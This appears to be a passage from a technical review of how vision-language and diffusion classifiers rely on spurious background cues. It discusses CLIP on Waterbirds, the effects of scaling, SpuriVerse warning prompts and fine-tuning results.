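The worst group here scores 70.1%, more than twice as high as in the 2026 test. The unusual background still lowers accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. A variant called CLIPpy was less sensitive to the background, although it was trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million.

Ye and colleagues found worst-group accuracies between 27.5% and 50.0% for three versions of CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. Part of this spread may come from the wording of the prompts. Suppose an image of a duck on a lake has a similarity of 0.26 to "waterbird" and 0.24 to "landbird", and a forest background reduces the difference by 0.03. The model then misclassifies the duck in the forest. A different wording that adds 0.02 to every "waterbird" similarity would correct this error,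 even though the forest still reduces the difference by 0.03.

Low worst-group accuracy can therefore result from prompts that favour one class as well as from dependence on the background. In the test by Roder and Schweighofer, CLIP's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes. The words "waterbird" and "landbird" were probably part of the problem. Swapping the backgrounds while keeping the same birds and prompts would show how much of the error was due to the background.

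Ye and colleagues try to choose a better prompt for each image by comparing 80 templates, such as "a photo of a", and using the one that gives the largest difference between the highest and lowest class similarity. They argue that a prompt tied to the background makes the wrong class look almost as good as the right one, so a large difference suggests that the prompt is less affected by the background.

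Across the five models, this raised average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9%. But a randomly chosen template reached 40.1%, which accounts for about two fifths of the gain. For ALIGN, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 47.0%. A large difference between the classes may also arise because the model is confidently relying on the forest background, and the program cannot detect this.

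CLIP also fails on unusual backgrounds outside the Waterbirds dataset. In a test of distinguishing spiders from crabs in *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP correctly classified only about 42% of spiders on a beach.

### Larger models and more training data

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested whether bigger image-text models are more robust. They ran 194 public models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars without training them for the task. They used ImageNet to measure general accuracy. UrbanCars is the only one of the other two that tests whether models rely on backgrounds, and it combines the background with a second object as a cue.

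The table shows rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The correlation of 0.05 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them. On the worst group of UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

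Size may still help against a misleading background. For UrbanCars images where only the background was unusual, the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.49, almost the same as when the background and the second object were both usual (0.52). It fell to 0.25 when only the second object was unusual and to 0.16 when both were. The overall result also depends somewhat on the prompts. With the 80 prompt templates commonly used for ImageNet, the correlation for the worst group rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

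Some individual results are hard to explain by reliance on the cues alone. In the SigLIP 2 family, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 82.4% for the smallest model, 34.4% for the next size and 50.4% for the largest. The task has two classes, urban and country cars, described by words such as "sedan" and "pickup". A model that favours one of these classes whatever the scene can have very low worst-group accuracy, as in the Waterbirds example.

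The quality of the training data may matter more than model size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but these averages don't control for network type. Models trained on DFN-2B, another filtered dataset of the same size, averaged 62.8%, about the same as those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B (62.2%). Models trained on filtered or larger datasets still tended to do better in comparisons that changed only the data.

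A good score on one dataset also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The version of CLIP that scored 31.5% on Waterbirds was one of only six models in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, where its worst-group accuracy was 78.4%.

*From What to How* (2025) is more favourable to large models. It found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious cues, which included more than backgrounds, and that larger versions of CLIP did better. CLIP did worse when a picture contained text or a class name had two meanings, such as "crane". Switching models may leave the same classes vulnerable. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that the same classes tended to lose the most accuracy when their usual cues were missing. These losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

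### Classifying with an image generator

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion can also classify images. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed version of the image, and the model predicts this noise with the help of a prompt. If the prompt describes the image well, the prediction should be more accurate. The program therefore chooses the prompt $c$ with the lowest average error:

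$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $w_t$ is the weight of each noise level.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared Stable Diffusion 2 with a version of CLIP that uses the same text network. They used 20 ImageNet classes and several altered backgrounds. The diffusion classifier needs 1,000 predictions per image to compare 20 prompts at 50 noise levels.

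| Background | Diffusion classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated from a caption of the image | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting colours lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 points and conflicting textures by 19, compared with 6 and 7 for CLIP. The paper's summary gives CLIP's loss as about 2 points, which doesn't match the paper's figures. Removing the background hardly affected CLIP but lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points. Some of the loss on textures may come from distraction, as in the experiments by Sehwag and colleagues.

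Fathi and colleagues trace the problem to how the program adds up the error over the whole image. The error on the object was only 0.40 to 0.50 times the error on the background when backgrounds were ordinary, and 0.25 to 0.35 times when colours and textures conflicted.

Only differences in error between prompts affect the answer, so a large background error has no effect if it is the same for every prompt. But even a small difference can change the answer when the background fills most of the picture. Suppose a duck covers a tenth of a forest scene. Compared with "landbird", the prompt "waterbird" lowers the average error on the duck by 0.05 but raises it on the forest by 0.01. Averaged over the whole image, the duck contributes 0.005 in favour of "waterbird" and the forest contributes 0.009 against it, so the program chooses "landbird".

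Fathi and colleagues found the same tendency in Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different type of network. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% on original backgrounds to 26.7% on conflicting textures. It was a much weaker classifier to begin with, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable.

### Warning a model about misleading cues

The instruction that helped Qwen3-VL mentions the background, so it is useful only to someone who already suspects that the background is the problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested a more general warning on models that answer questions about images.

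The researchers first collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers then selected 194 errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 questions, each with its own type of cue.

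Backgrounds account for a minority of these cues. The most eye-catching object in the scene misleads the model in 37% of the questions, and an object that often appears with another misleads it in 33%. Background context is one of four categories that share the remaining 30%. In one example of background context, the model describes a person as wet because there is a lake nearby.

The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the original questions correctly, and the best closed model answered 37.1%, both below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to the researchers choosing questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o scored only 15.3% on them, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes. On the generated images with the cue, the best score was 51.5%.

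The warning said that the image might contain spurious features and asked the model to describe them, and then give an answer that didn't rely on them. The table compares this prompt with the plain question and with a request to reason step by step.

| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
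| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

The warning helped all three models and changed their accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points, so there is little risk in trying it. But the models still got about half or more of the misleading questions wrong.

### Training a large model further

Yang and colleagues also trained two of these models on part of SpuriVerse and tested them on types of cue absent from the training data. The first column of the table describes the additional training data.

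| Further training | Qwen2.5-VL, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2, unseen cues | Llama 3.2, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original misleading questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

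Training on generated images more than doubled Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on unseen cues, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on such shortcuts for part of their normal performance. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in the misleading questions but usually right in ordinary ones. Adding ordinary questions to the training set recovered about half of the loss, but somewhat lowered accuracy on the unseen cues.

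Further training can also make a large model less robust. *Spuriosity Rankings* kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet. The model's robustness, relative to what its overall accuracy would predict, dropped significantly. This is probably because classes in ImageNet, unlike those in the balanced sets used for last-layer retraining, tend to appear in their usual surroundings, so the new layer can learn to use the background again. A developer who adapts CLIP to photographs of ducks on lakes and woodpeckers in forests should repeat the background tests on the adapted model.
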